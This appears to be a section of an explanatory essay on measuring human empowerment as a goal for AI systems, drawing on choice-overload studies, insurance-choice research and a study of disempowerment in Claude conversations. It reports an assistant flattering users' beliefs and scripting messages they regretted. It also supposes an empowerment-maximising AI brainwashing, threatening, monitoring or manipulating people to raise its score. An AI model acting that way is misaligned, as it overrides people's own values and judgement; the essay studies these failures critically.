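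Questions that narrow down the outcomes help a person only if she understands them. "Indoors or outdoors?" is easy to answer, but a system that sorted outcomes by chemical composition might ask ten questions that meant nothing to her, and she would have to guess. She also needs correct beliefs about where the outcomes lead. A villager who wants to keep her wells full could answer every question confidently and still choose "divert the river" because she doesn't realize it would dry them up.

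A person who chooses by answering a series of questions needs a goal before she starts. Someone who knows she wants the garden watered can answer ten questions about it, but someone browsing for a present often finds out what she wants by looking at the options, and the questions hide nearly all of them. The person who writes the questions also decides which outcomes she sees together, and could use this to steer her.

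A chance to correct errors would make the sequence safer. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often a system should ask for confirmation before obeying an order. In one example, the system can do A or B, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting the right task is 89%. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when she doesn't, the chance rises to 96%. A second request for confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would reduce the chance more than catching the remaining errors would raise it.

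"Go back" is an extra option, and it increases her power because it makes the other options more reliable. If we only counted buttons, adding it would look the same as adding one more song.

### Can't she just ignore the extra options?

In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the assumption that extra options cannot do any harm, according to *Dworkin on Choice*, a set of notes for a university course. Many people hold this assumption, reasoning that a person can take a new option if she likes it and carry on as before if she doesn't.

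Economists have a precise version of the assumption. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later, when she will know her tastes better. She values a menu *A* at

V(A) = Σ π(s) · max over x in A of u(x, s).

Here *s* is a taste she might turn out to have, π(s) can be read as its probability, and u(x, s) is what item *x* would be worth to her if she had that taste. Suppose she is equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow, and the drink she wants is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. A menu with only tea is worth 0.5 to her, and one with both is worth 1. Adding dishwater leaves the menu's value at 1, because she will never choose it. In this model, adding an item never makes a menu worse, because it cannot lower the value of the best item already there.

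The model gives good reasons to keep options open, especially for a person who expects to change. But it assumes that she will see every option, know how much she would value each one and compare them without effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made a similar point in *Harmful Options* (2008). He accepts that an ideal reasoner can ignore an alternative she knows to be worse, but argues that a reasoner with limited computing ability has to use some of it to find out that the alternative is worse. He gives the example of a one-line chess program, which could never lose if its only legal move were always the winning one.

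She also has to know which alternative is worse. One commenter on the essay compared a blind choice between a lady and one tiger with the same choice when there are two tigers. The second tiger reduces the chance of finding the lady from a half to a third, even for someone with unlimited time to think. Another commenter observed that an offer can harm anyone who believes it is better than it is.

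Later economic models included the burden of thinking, but they differ on whether a longer menu can leave a person worse off. In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (2010), Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver described a person who decides how much to think before she chooses. The burden depends on how much she thinks, not on the length of the menu. Adding an item leaves her no worse off, because she can think as much as before and choose from the old items. In *The Price of Flexibility* (2013), Pietro Ortoleva let the burden depend on the menu itself. Under that assumption, a twentieth kettle in a shop leaves her worse off if it raises the expected value of her purchase by €1 but takes €3 worth of her time to consider.

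These models differ in whether a person can ignore added options without loss, which depends a lot on where the options are placed. Suppose a person with β = 3 has a panel of 19 buttons, and a system wants to offer her 1,005 more. If it mixes them in with the old ones, her chance of finding a given old button falls from 53% to 1.9%. If it puts them on a second panel behind a single button marked "more", her chance falls only to 51%. The total number of outcomes is the same in both layouts, but she can ignore the second panel because she knows that everything she used before is on the first.

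Even a panel that a person could easily master takes time to read. Spending eight and a half minutes on 1,024 labels is reasonable for one important decision, and she may only have to do it once if she makes the same choice repeatedly. But reading a hundred such panels would take over fourteen hours. Each panel might add to her power if it were the only one, while all of them together would leave her no time to pursue her goals. A measure applied to each panel separately would miss this loss.

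People sometimes choose to shorten a menu. One commenter on *Harmful Options* always orders last in a restaurant and copies one of his companions. If the menu has 64 dishes and his four companions each order a different one, this reduces a 6-bit choice to a 2-bit one. At β = 3, his chance of picking the best dish among his options rises from 24% to 87%. At ζ = 2, his measured power still falls from 1.90 to 1.60 bits, because he has given up 60 dishes.

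### Harm from options that a person rejects

In some of Dworkin's examples, extra options have drawbacks even when nobody makes a mistake. Deciding takes effort, and it makes people responsible for things that used to be a matter of chance. Before prenatal testing, parents did not choose whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. Parents who can have the test and end the pregnancy have made a decision whatever they do, and other people may hold them responsible for it. Dworkin's cases show that more choice is sometimes undesirable, but not that it usually makes people worse off.

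The philosopher David Velleman used the same idea to oppose a legal right to euthanasia in *Against the Right to Die*. A patient without this right stays alive by default, but once she has it, staying alive becomes her choice, and she may feel that she has to justify it to her family. Velleman argues that the right can therefore harm even patients who decide wisely whether to use it. He distinguishes this harm from the danger that some patients would choose death by mistake. He draws no final conclusion, since he does not weigh his argument against the case for the right.

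*Making Suicide an Option* (2009), a blog post about Velleman's argument, retells his simpler example of a dinner invitation. Suppose a person would most like to stay at home without offending anybody. If a neighbour invites her to dinner, she gains the option of going, but she can now stay at home only by refusing, which she likes less than staying at home without having been invited.

The invitation would raise her goal-attainment power from 0 bits, when only one outcome was possible, to 1 bit, because she can now choose reliably between two. Even if the system counted "at home, not invited" as a separate goal that she has lost, the two outcomes she has gained would outweigh the loss. Non-obstruction would detect the problem if the protected set included that goal, because she can no longer achieve it.

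Velleman also gives the example of a shop cashier who is safer if she cannot open the safe, because a robber has a reason to threaten her if she knows the combination. The extra ability reduces her control over what happens to her because it changes what other people do. Goal-attainment power can account for this, since her chance of reaching each goal depends on how others behave. A system with a good model of robbers would predict that knowing the combination lowers her chance of getting home unharmed. Channel capacity could miss this effect if the calculation held the robber's behaviour fixed.

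Yudkowsky describes ways that extra options can harm a person without involving other people. He imagines a computer game in which every level has a corridor that bypasses all the enemies and leads to the same rewards. Even if a player never uses the corridor, she knows each time she shoots an alien that she didn't have to. He also imagines a devil who ruins someone's life by offering her a series of bargains that she always refuses.

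Regret can have a similar effect. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models a person who has to choose before she knows what she will want. Suppose she orders lunch in the morning, and will want soup on six days in ten and stew on the other four. The dish she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If the canteen only serves soup, lunch is worth 0.6 on average. If it also serves stew, she should still order soup, but on four days in ten she will wish she had ordered stew. If that regret lowers the value of lunch by 0.5 each time, lunch is now worth 0.4 on average. Adding stew has made her worse off, even though she never orders it and never makes an unreasonable choice.

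The cashier loses power, and so does a person who spends time reading labels, because she can't use that time for anything else. The parents, the player and the diner have at least as much control as before, though they may be less happy with it. Someone could accept all of Dworkin's examples and still say that the extra options gave these people more power. On that view, an AI system that only tried to increase their power would have no reason to withhold the options.

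### Options for which people's values are not ready

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, raised a different worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). He argued that AI systems might corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. They could offer things that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, as games and social media already are for some people. They could also give people new powers so fast that their moral development could not keep up, and their values would no longer give sensible answers.

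Suppose a system offers to erase a widow's grief by altering her memories of her husband. It explains the procedure clearly, predicts the results correctly and will do exactly what she asks. The option is therefore effective, but nothing in her life has given her a way to judge whether she should want it. If she says yes on a bad day, the procedure may change her so much that she won't regret it, even though her earlier self would have.

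Goal-attainment power cannot capture this problem because it takes each goal as given. "My grief is gone" counts as one more goal she can now reach with certainty, so her score rises. More labels or better questions would not help either, since she isn't missing any information about the option.

Contraception and organ transplants raised questions that earlier moral traditions had hardly considered, and societies took decades to work out at least partial answers. A capable AI system might produce many such unfamiliar options in a year. Delay would help with options that can wait, but it would help less with those that are hard to resist or that people feel forced to take because others have taken them.

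Yudkowsky asks what someone with a much better understanding of people should do when she knows they will choose wrongly. He doubts that offering them the choice is benevolent, but he also thinks that removing all of people's choices would not help them. A commenter on his essay asks who could be trusted to remove choices. Another points out that letting people decide for themselves which choices to remove works only if they can tell when their own judgement is reliable; the widow, for example, would have to recognise that she is not ready to make this decision.

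## What happens to real people when options multiply?

If Heitzig and Potham's model is right, people gain power as a menu grows, then lose it once their mistakes outweigh the extra choice. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on long menus, but most recorded whether people bought something or how satisfied they felt. Neither measure shows whether people got what they wanted, which is what makes an option effective.

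In the best-known experiment, reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop and displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

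Iyengar and Lepper also asked people to choose a chocolate from a set of 6 or 30. People who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, while people who chose from 6 gave theirs 6.3. When the researchers then offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12% of the people who had seen 30 chocolates accepted, compared with 48% of those who had seen 6.

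A shopper who leaves the table of 24 jams without buying any may have wanted jam but given up on choosing, or she may have decided she didn't need it. The coupons don't show which happened. Satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because a person might find the best chocolate of 30 and still be disappointed if the large display had raised her hopes.

Researchers also choose exotic products to avoid those about which people have firm preferences. Someone who already loves apricot jam would go straight to it and ignore the other 23 jams. As a result, most participants start without a particular goal. Goal-attainment power measures how reliably a person reaches her goals, so these experiments leave out most of what it covers.

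### An average near zero

Later researchers often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. Each effect was the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, with a positive number meaning that the larger menu had the worse result. The effect was 0.77 in the jam experiment and 0.88 in the chocolate experiment, but the average over all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

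One of those comparisons, in a German supermarket, repeated the jam experiment with 504 participants, about twice as many as the original, and found practically no difference between the menus. Attempts to repeat the chocolate experiment, with chocolates and with jelly beans, also failed to reproduce its result. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that published experiments showed overload somewhat more often than unpublished ones, and that newer experiments showed it less often than older ones. This suggests that journals were at first more likely to publish the surprising result, which made it look more common than it was.

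Evidence from real shops is mixed too. When shops cut the number of products in a category, sales sometimes rose, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

The length of a menu can matter even if its average effect is near zero. The results varied more than chance would explain, and some experiments found large effects in one direction or the other. The average also depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. It might well have been higher if they had hurried more of their participants.

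### When does a longer menu cause trouble?

Several experiments compared the same two menu lengths under different conditions. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber (2010) described pencils to people by either one feature or six. Inbar and colleagues (2008) put some people under time pressure as they chose a chocolate. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar (2008) compared people who knew a lot about coffee with people who knew little, and Chernev (2003) compared people who had an ideal chocolate in mind with people who did not. The results, on the scale that Scheibehenne and colleagues used, were:

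| Easier and harder condition | Menus compared | What the researchers measured | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per pencil, or six | 6 and 30 | Satisfaction | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| No time pressure, or time pressure | 6 and 30 | Satisfaction | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Familiar with coffee, or unfamiliar | 5 and 50 | Satisfaction | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Ideal chocolate in mind, or none | 4 and 16 | Strength of preference for the chosen item | −0.36 | 0.72 |

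In every row of the table, the longer menu caused clear trouble only in the harder condition. The samples were small, with at most 80 participants per result and only 21 for each of the two from the time-pressure experiment, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. But a theory of limited attention would predict this pattern. The pencil experiment also shows that the number of options is a poor measure of how much a person has to take in. Six pencils with six features each involve 36 facts, while thirty pencils with one feature each involve only 30.

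In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and concluded that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they prefer, or they mainly want to spend little effort on the choice. Once the researchers took these four conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect. They agree with the earlier analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues that the effect of adding options depends on the circumstances, but the two teams differ on whether anyone can yet predict when it will be harmful. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no condition that was enough to produce overload reliably, while Chernev and colleagues found that each of their four had a reliable influence.

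Having to give reasons may be another such condition. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne's team asked people (598 of them, according to Jarrett's 2009 *Is less always more?*) to choose among restaurants, charities and pieces of music. A longer list of charities made people less willing to choose one when they knew they would have to justify the choice later. This effect resembles Velleman's worry about options that people feel obliged to explain to others, and it could happen even to someone who knows which charity she prefers.

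The experiments in the 2010 analysis recorded satisfaction, whether people chose anything, how much they consumed, or how firmly they stuck to their choice, none of which directly measures control. But the difference between people with and without clear preferences is relevant to power. People who know what they want, and so most resemble the model's chooser, seem to do at least as well with a longer menu.

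### Choosing a plan that is worse whatever happens

If one option is better than another for everyone, researchers can recognise that choosing the worse one is a mistake without knowing what a person wants. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied such a choice among 23,894 employees of an American firm. The firm offered a long menu of health insurance plans that differed only in their price and in how they divided medical bills between the employee and the insurer.

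Economists call an option *dominated* if another option is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some. Suppose two health plans are identical except for their price and their deductible, the amount an employee pays each year before the insurance starts to pay. One has a $1,000 deductible, and the other has a $500 deductible but costs $600 more per year. An employee who stays healthy loses $600 by choosing the lower deductible. If she has large medical bills, the lower deductible saves her $500, but she is still $100 worse off. At this firm, almost every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one.

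Most employees chose a dominated plan. They overspent by the equivalent of 24% of the price of the plans they chose. Low-income employees made this mistake more often, although they could least afford it.

Low satisfaction would be much weaker evidence that these employees lacked control. The diner in Sarver's model regrets ordering soup on the days when she wants stew, even though soup was the sensible order. An employee with a dominated plan may be content with it because she doesn't know she could have had the same care for less money. Her choice is a mistake regardless of how she feels, how ill she becomes or how much risk she is willing to take, as long as she would rather keep the money.

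Bhargava and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices between plans and concluded that the employees chose as they did mainly because people did not understand health insurance. The length or complexity of the menu was not the main reason. Neither was an informed dislike of high deductibles, although a person who could not find $1,000 at short notice might willingly pay extra to avoid a large bill.

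A shorter menu would probably not have helped much, because an employee who believes that a low deductible is always the safer choice will pick the dominated plan even from a list of two. Like the villager who diverts the river, she can find the option she wants but is wrong about what it will do.

Most employees also failed to move to a better plan the following year. A person at a blank panel can learn by trying the buttons and seeing what each one does, but an employee sees only what she paid under her own plan, not what she would have paid under another. Unless she calculates the difference herself, she could repeat the same mistake for decades.

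The finding shows that many people failed to get the same care at a lower cost, although it was available and nearly all of them would presumably have wanted it. Most people chose badly, but this does not show that they did worse than chance. If every plan came with four possible deductibles and only the version with the highest deductible was not dominated, a person choosing at random would pick a dominated plan three times in four.

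Goal-attainment power could miss this failure completely. Any employee who asks for a particular plan gets it, so if each plan counts as a separate goal, she always succeeds and her score rises with the number of plans. The score would reflect her mistake only if the goals included something like "pay as little as possible for this cover".

### Handing decisions to an AI system

An AI assistant can both produce options and pick one. A person who wants to write to a former partner can ask it for any number of drafts, or ask which one to send. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people might lose control in this way, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

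They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against them. A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI system filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. A second system rated the rest for three kinds of potential: whether the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, whether she was handing it moral judgements, and whether she was handing it decisions or actions that involved her values. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

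The levels for handing over judgement and decisions were roughly as follows:

| Level | Moral judgement | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps her work out her own values | She stays in charge, and gets help only with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | She sometimes asks its opinion but keeps the final say | She asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it what is right or wrong | She regularly hands over important but separate decisions |
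| Severe | She relies on it systematically for moral judgement | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, usually because the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already thought. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgement, and of users handing over decisions, were each less common but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

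Moderate cases were more common. Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 13,172 conversations in which people handed over decisions at a moderate or severe level, and 7,883 in which they handed over moral judgement, which would be about 0.9% and 0.5% of the sample. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

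In some of these conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. The assistant told them the exact words and emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending, and they seem to have followed its advice. Others asked whether their partner was manipulative and accepted the assistant's judgment.

A person can hand over a decision without losing control. A patient who follows her doctor's advice, for example, may get exactly the result she wants. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not the same as disempowerment, so they also looked for signs that deference had done harm. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, people had apparently acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, or about 720, people had apparently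 adopted false beliefs. Both figures probably understate the problem, because many people who regret a message never return to tell the assistant.

The people who regretted their messages had understood the words and could select them easily, but they did not foresee how recipients would react or how they themselves would feel after sending them. A collection of well-written drafts can therefore contain few effective options for someone who wants to mend a relationship in her own voice.

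Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, of inauthentic judgements or actions. People rated the assistant lower when they noticed that something had gone wrong. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

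Developers often use ratings like these to train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will like and helps shape the assistant's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so selecting answers this way would neither have solved the problem nor made it much worse.

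Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The researchers could not tell why. People may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant, or a different group of people may have started to leave ratings. The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. It also does not compare what people did with what they would have done without the assistant, and some might have taken equally bad advice from a friend.

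It also doesn't show that having too many options makes people hand over decisions. A person with a blank message box could write almost anything, and she might ask for a script to cope with that, but she might also ask for one if she had only two drafts to choose from. An experiment to test this would have to vary the number of drafts and record both how often people let the assistant choose and whether the result was what they had wanted.

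### Does power rise and fall as predicted?

The experiments on shoppers give no clear sign of a best menu size. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for a curve relating the size of the large menu to the amount of overload, but the best one explained only 2% of the variation between results.

This is less damaging to the prediction than it sounds, because the best menu size differs from person to person. Suppose the participants are Boltzmann-rational choosers with ζ = 2, in the typical experiment that compares 7 options with 34. Someone whose best menu has 5 options loses 1.1 bits of power with the longer menu, while someone whose best menu has 50 options gains 1.2 bits. If the participants were split equally between these two types, the average would barely change, even though the longer menu made a large difference to everyone.

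Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that if choice overload exists, satisfaction must rise before it falls as options are added, because people generally prefer some choice to none. An experiment that compares only two menu sizes may therefore find that the larger menu raises satisfaction, lowers it or makes no difference, depending on where satisfaction peaks. They worked out mathematically what pattern of conflicting results would appear if the peak moved with the circumstances, and found that pattern in existing experiments. They expect satisfaction to peak at more options for people who know the products, and probably at fewer for people in a hurry.

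That is close to the power formula, in which the best menu is longer for a more reliable chooser. But Zhang and Xu infer the curve from experiments that were not designed to measure it. Satisfaction could also peak at a different menu size from control, and the chocolate experiment and the ratings of Claude both give reasons to expect the two to diverge.

Other evidence counts against the Boltzmann model's assumption that each new option is chosen by mistake as often as each old one. Real people take shortcuts, such as settling for the first option that is good enough, as Simon suggested in 1955, or ruling out whole groups of options because of one feature. Jacob Jacoby, who first proposed that consumers suffer from information overload, later concluded that in most situations they stop far short of overloading themselves. If so, mistakes grow more slowly than the model assumes, and a person's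 power may keep rising well beyond the predicted peak.

The health plans show a different weakness in the model. In the model, a shorter menu always makes the person more likely to choose correctly. But the employees mainly misunderstood what they were buying, and removing most of the plans would not have corrected that. An AI system that relied on the model might shorten every menu and still leave people with options they could not use.

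A direct test would be to give people a definite goal, such as finding the cheapest phone with a certain camera, and count how many succeed as the list grows from ten phones to a thousand. The jam and chocolate experiments did not include such a task.

### From supermarkets to superintelligent environments

Shopping experiments offer far fewer options than an AI system could. The largest menu in the 2010 analysis had 300 wallpapers, and most had between 24 and 30 options. People usually knew the type of product, even when the flavours were exotic, and their choices had few lasting consequences. Most experiments lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about what people could learn to handle with practice.

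Some of these differences, such as longer menus and less familiar options, would probably make choices harder. But a capable assistant, which shoppers in the experiments did not have, could make them easier by answering questions and searching the list. We therefore should not use the jam experiment to forecast what happens with a million options, or take the average of 0.02 as reassurance.

Insurance is more like a superintelligent environment, because people choose between options they do not understand and the results depend on rules somebody else wrote. But insurance rules fit on a page and stay fixed for a year, so Bhargava and colleagues could add up premiums and deductibles to show that a plan was dominated. If an option's results depended on how thousands of AI systems would respond to it, people might choose dominated options just as often, and economists would be unable to detect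 it.

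## Should power be measured for people as they are or as they could become?

Most employees in the insurance study bought plans that cost them more than another plan on the menu, whatever happened. After an hour's lesson on deductibles, many of them would presumably have chosen better from the same menu. So to measure how much power the menu gave them, we have to decide whether to assess the employees as they were or as they would have been after the lesson.

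An AI system could score a person's options by how she decides now, by how she would decide with full information, or by how she could learn to decide. Full information and learning fix different problems. The villager who wants to keep her wells full would leave the river alone if she knew everything about it. A chess beginner who could force checkmate already has all the information, but needs years of practice to find the moves.

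The choice affects what the system does. Suppose a panel has 64 buttons, eight with English labels and 56 with Hungarian ones. The person at the panel reads only English, but a six-month course would teach her enough Hungarian. She can get any of the eight English outcomes reliably, and has to guess among the other 56. The system can add 64 more Hungarian buttons or teach her the course. If each outcome is a separate goal and ζ is 2, her goal-attainment power is:

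| Version of the person | Now | With 64 more Hungarian buttons | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she now decides | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| With full information | 6.0 bits | 7.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| As she could learn to decide | 5.8 bits | 6.8 bits | 6.0 bits |

The last row assumes that she would pass the course and counts each goal for 1% less per month of delay.

The system gains only by teaching her if it scores her as she now decides. Scoring her as fully informed rewards only adding buttons, because the score is already calculated as if she could read Hungarian. Scoring her by what she could learn has nearly the same fault. That score includes the benefit of the course before she takes it, so the system gains 1.0 bits by adding buttons and less than 0.2 by teaching.

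This might seem to make the present version shortsighted, since it gives no credit for anything she will be able to do later. But a system can score her as she is at each moment and then add up the moments. Heitzig and Potham do this in their measure of long-term power. For one person and the simplest parameter values, it reduces to

L = −log₂ Σ γᵗ · 2^(−Iₜ), where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

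Here Iₜ is her power in month *t*, and γ sets how much weight the system gives to later months. Suppose her power would stay at 3 bits without the course. The course takes up so much of her time that her power falls to 2 bits for six months, but afterwards it rises permanently to 6 bits. At γ = 0.99 the course raises *L* from −3.6 to −1.6, so the system teaches her, but at γ = 0.8 it lowers *L* from 0.7 to 0.1, so the system does not.

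A patient system therefore has a reason to teach her even if it never credits her with abilities she lacks. This approach seems the best of the options, because the score rises only when she has learned something. The system must still forecast whether she will finish the course, and it could be wrong.

### A child at the top of the stairs

In an online discussion of AI systems that aim to empower people, a commenter objected that people are not rational, so the systems might empower them to make mistakes. His examples included fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs and sockets that hide live wires. Most people are glad to have these safeguards, even though they all remove options.

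Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, had proposed human empowerment as an almost sufficient goal for AI, and he replied that the examples support his view. Death and disability take away nearly all of a person's options, so a fence that prevents a fall can empower her overall. The commenter answered that the system would count the fence as empowering only if it expected her to fall. A perfectly rational person would avoid falling anyway, so the fence would only remove her option of jumping down the stairs. The objective therefore has to specify that the system should empower people with human-level rationality, and the commenter thought that modelling human irrationality was most of the difficulty of making AI safe.

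Cannell said that modelling irrationality is unnecessary and generally a mistake. He asked the commenter to consider a child who does not understand what a fence is for. He argued that an AI system would be wrong to calculate her empowerment from her view of the world. It should use its own, better view, which includes the risk that she will be killed or disabled without the fence, and put the fence up.

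A numerical example helps to show where each of them is right. Suppose a child has eight toys upstairs, each a possible goal, and open stairs add a ninth goal, getting down to the hall. Without a fence, she falls on 30% of days and reaches none of her goals on those days. Her goal-attainment power at ζ = 2 is 2.1 bits without the fence and 3 bits with it. An older child who never falls has 3.2 bits without the fence and 3 with it. The fence increases a child's power if she would otherwise fall on more than about 6% of days.

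If the young child falls because she is unsteady, Cannell can treat her stumbles like gusts of wind, as noise between her action and its result, and he doesn't need a theory of irrationality. Channel capacity without the fence is then 70% of log₂ 9, or 2.2 bits, and the fence again raises it to 3 bits.

The calculation changes if the child is steady on her feet but thinks the stairs are a slide, because she now falls as a result of her own decision. The ideal chooser in the formula for channel capacity would never throw herself down the stairs, so the fence appears to remove an option without protecting her from anything. Giving the system better information about the stairs doesn't help, because it can already predict what happens to a child who jumps. It also has to predict that she will jump, which requires accounting for her mistaken beliefs.

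So the system should use its own knowledge to predict what each action leads to, and a model of the child to predict which action she will take. Cannell's example supports the first part, and the commenter's argument supports the second. In a comment on his original proposal, Cannell accepted that a version of the measure for people would probably have to consider their actual ability to plan.

The commenter may have overstated how hard this is. Someone who only watches a person avoid the eastern road cannot tell whether she dislikes it or has never heard of it. But measuring goal-attainment power only requires predicting what she would do if she had a given goal, and researchers can test some of these predictions by giving people a task and watching. The hardest predictions to test would be those about goals that people will form only in surroundings that don't exist yet.

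### Giving her money or changing what she wants

Under a good measure, the fence would come down when a child grows up. A system could also change an adult, and not every change that raised her score would be an improvement. In a comment on Cannell's proposal, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared two ways a system could spend a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday onwards she gathers more resources herself. Byrnes considered the first good and the second bad, and he did not see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish them.

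Cannell replied that an AI system more capable than people would make wealth more effectively by itself than by changing a person into someone who could make it. That is probably true, but it only covers how the money is made. Suppose the system gives someone €100,000 and she wants to spend it on a year of travel with friends. If the measure counts the options that the money keeps open, her score falls as she spends it, so the system would still have an incentive to make her want to save, even though it earned the money itself.

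In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes makes this objection in general terms. People want power largely to exchange it for other things, such as beauty, friendship and fun. An AI that cares only about their power would prefer that they never make this exchange or want to make it. He imagines automatic contracts that coordinate people better than trust does. The AI might then remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, leaving them more powerful, and he would still think it had done something terrible.

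Byrnes's essay includes Cannell's replies to a draft. Cannell suggested that the system could aim to maximise people's power at a particular date, say 2048. How they used it in 2049 would then not affect the system's goal. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that particular problem, but the system would still have a reason to discourage spending in 2047 and to turn people into the sort who reach 2048 with as much power as possible. Cannell also suggested a separate model of what people want in the short term, and a conservative definition of humanity that would stop the system from changing people too much.

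That last condition would provide most of the protection for people, but it doesn't follow from the idea of empowerment. Someone would have to specify it separately and decide how much change is too much. A limit strict enough to rule out the brainwashing might also rule out education.

The objection applies less to goal-attainment power, because the year of travel can be one of the goals on the list. The money then counts because it would let her travel if that were her goal. But long-term power also includes the months after she comes home with nothing left. Another of Cannell's critics mentioned environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree as a protest. In the formula for *L*, an hour with no options adds as much to the sum as eight hours at 3 bits. A system that maximised *L* would therefore have a strong reason to talk a protester out of being tied up, even if she understood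 exactly what she was doing and would not change her mind however long she reflected.

This paternalism differs from the fence because the child is mistaken about the stairs, while the protester has made no mistake that better information or judgement would correct. Measuring her power based on how she actually decides accurately records what she has given up, but it does not show that anyone should stop her.

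### Moving her to where she chooses well

Heitzig and Potham point out that if the rationality parameter β depends on the situation, a system that maximises human power has an incentive to move people into situations where β is higher. At ζ = 2, raising β from 3 to 4 adds 1.0 bits on a panel of 19 buttons, about as much as doubling the number of reliable options, but less than 0.1 bits on a panel of two. So the incentive is strongest where the system has already given people a lot to choose from.

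The formula does not restrict how β rises. A system might raise it by bringing her decisions when she is rested, which would be welcome, but it might also do so by giving her a stimulant or keeping her away from relatives who interrupt her. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could estimate β from observation, and cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A system that followed this suggestion literally would have a reason to monitor people closely all day.

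A threat can also look like an improvement in judgement. In the Boltzmann formula, β multiplies the value of each outcome, so making a person want something twice as much has the same effect as doubling β. For example, a driver who will lose her job if she misses one turning watches the signs more carefully. Fear makes many people choose worse, and an accurate model would include that. But for people who concentrate better under threat, threatening them would raise their measured power.

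### Teaching her or making her easier to predict

An assistant might also raise its score by making people more predictable. Goal-attainment power rules out the crudest version of this. If the assistant trains a person to press the top button every time, she is perfectly predictable, but she gets the same outcome whatever she wants, so her power is 0 bits. She gains power only if her action changes reliably with her goal.

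Whether the system gains by changing the goals themselves depends on how the measure counts them. Suppose a person wants recorded music half the time, which she can always have, and wants to play a piece on the violin the other half, which she manages one time in five. The system can teach her until she succeeds four times in five, or persuade her to give up the violin. One way to measure her power gives both goals a permanent place on the list. The other weights each goal by how often she has it, as Heitzig and Potham suggest for a system that learns what people want. At ζ = 2 the scores are:

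| What the system does | Permanent list | Weighted by what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 bits | −0.94 bits |
| Teaches her the violin | 0.71 bits | −0.29 bits |
| Persuades her to give it up | 0.06 bits | 0 bits |

If the measure uses a permanent list of possible goals, the system gains nothing by talking someone out of the violin, because what she would achieve if she wanted to play still counts. If it weights goals by how much she wants them, the system can score higher by persuading her to give up the violin than by teaching her to play. This is a good argument for leaving actual desires out of the measure, although weights would help with other problems, such as access to a thousand songs counting for more than access to an ambulance. A designer could get some of both benefits by fixing the weights before the system can influence her.

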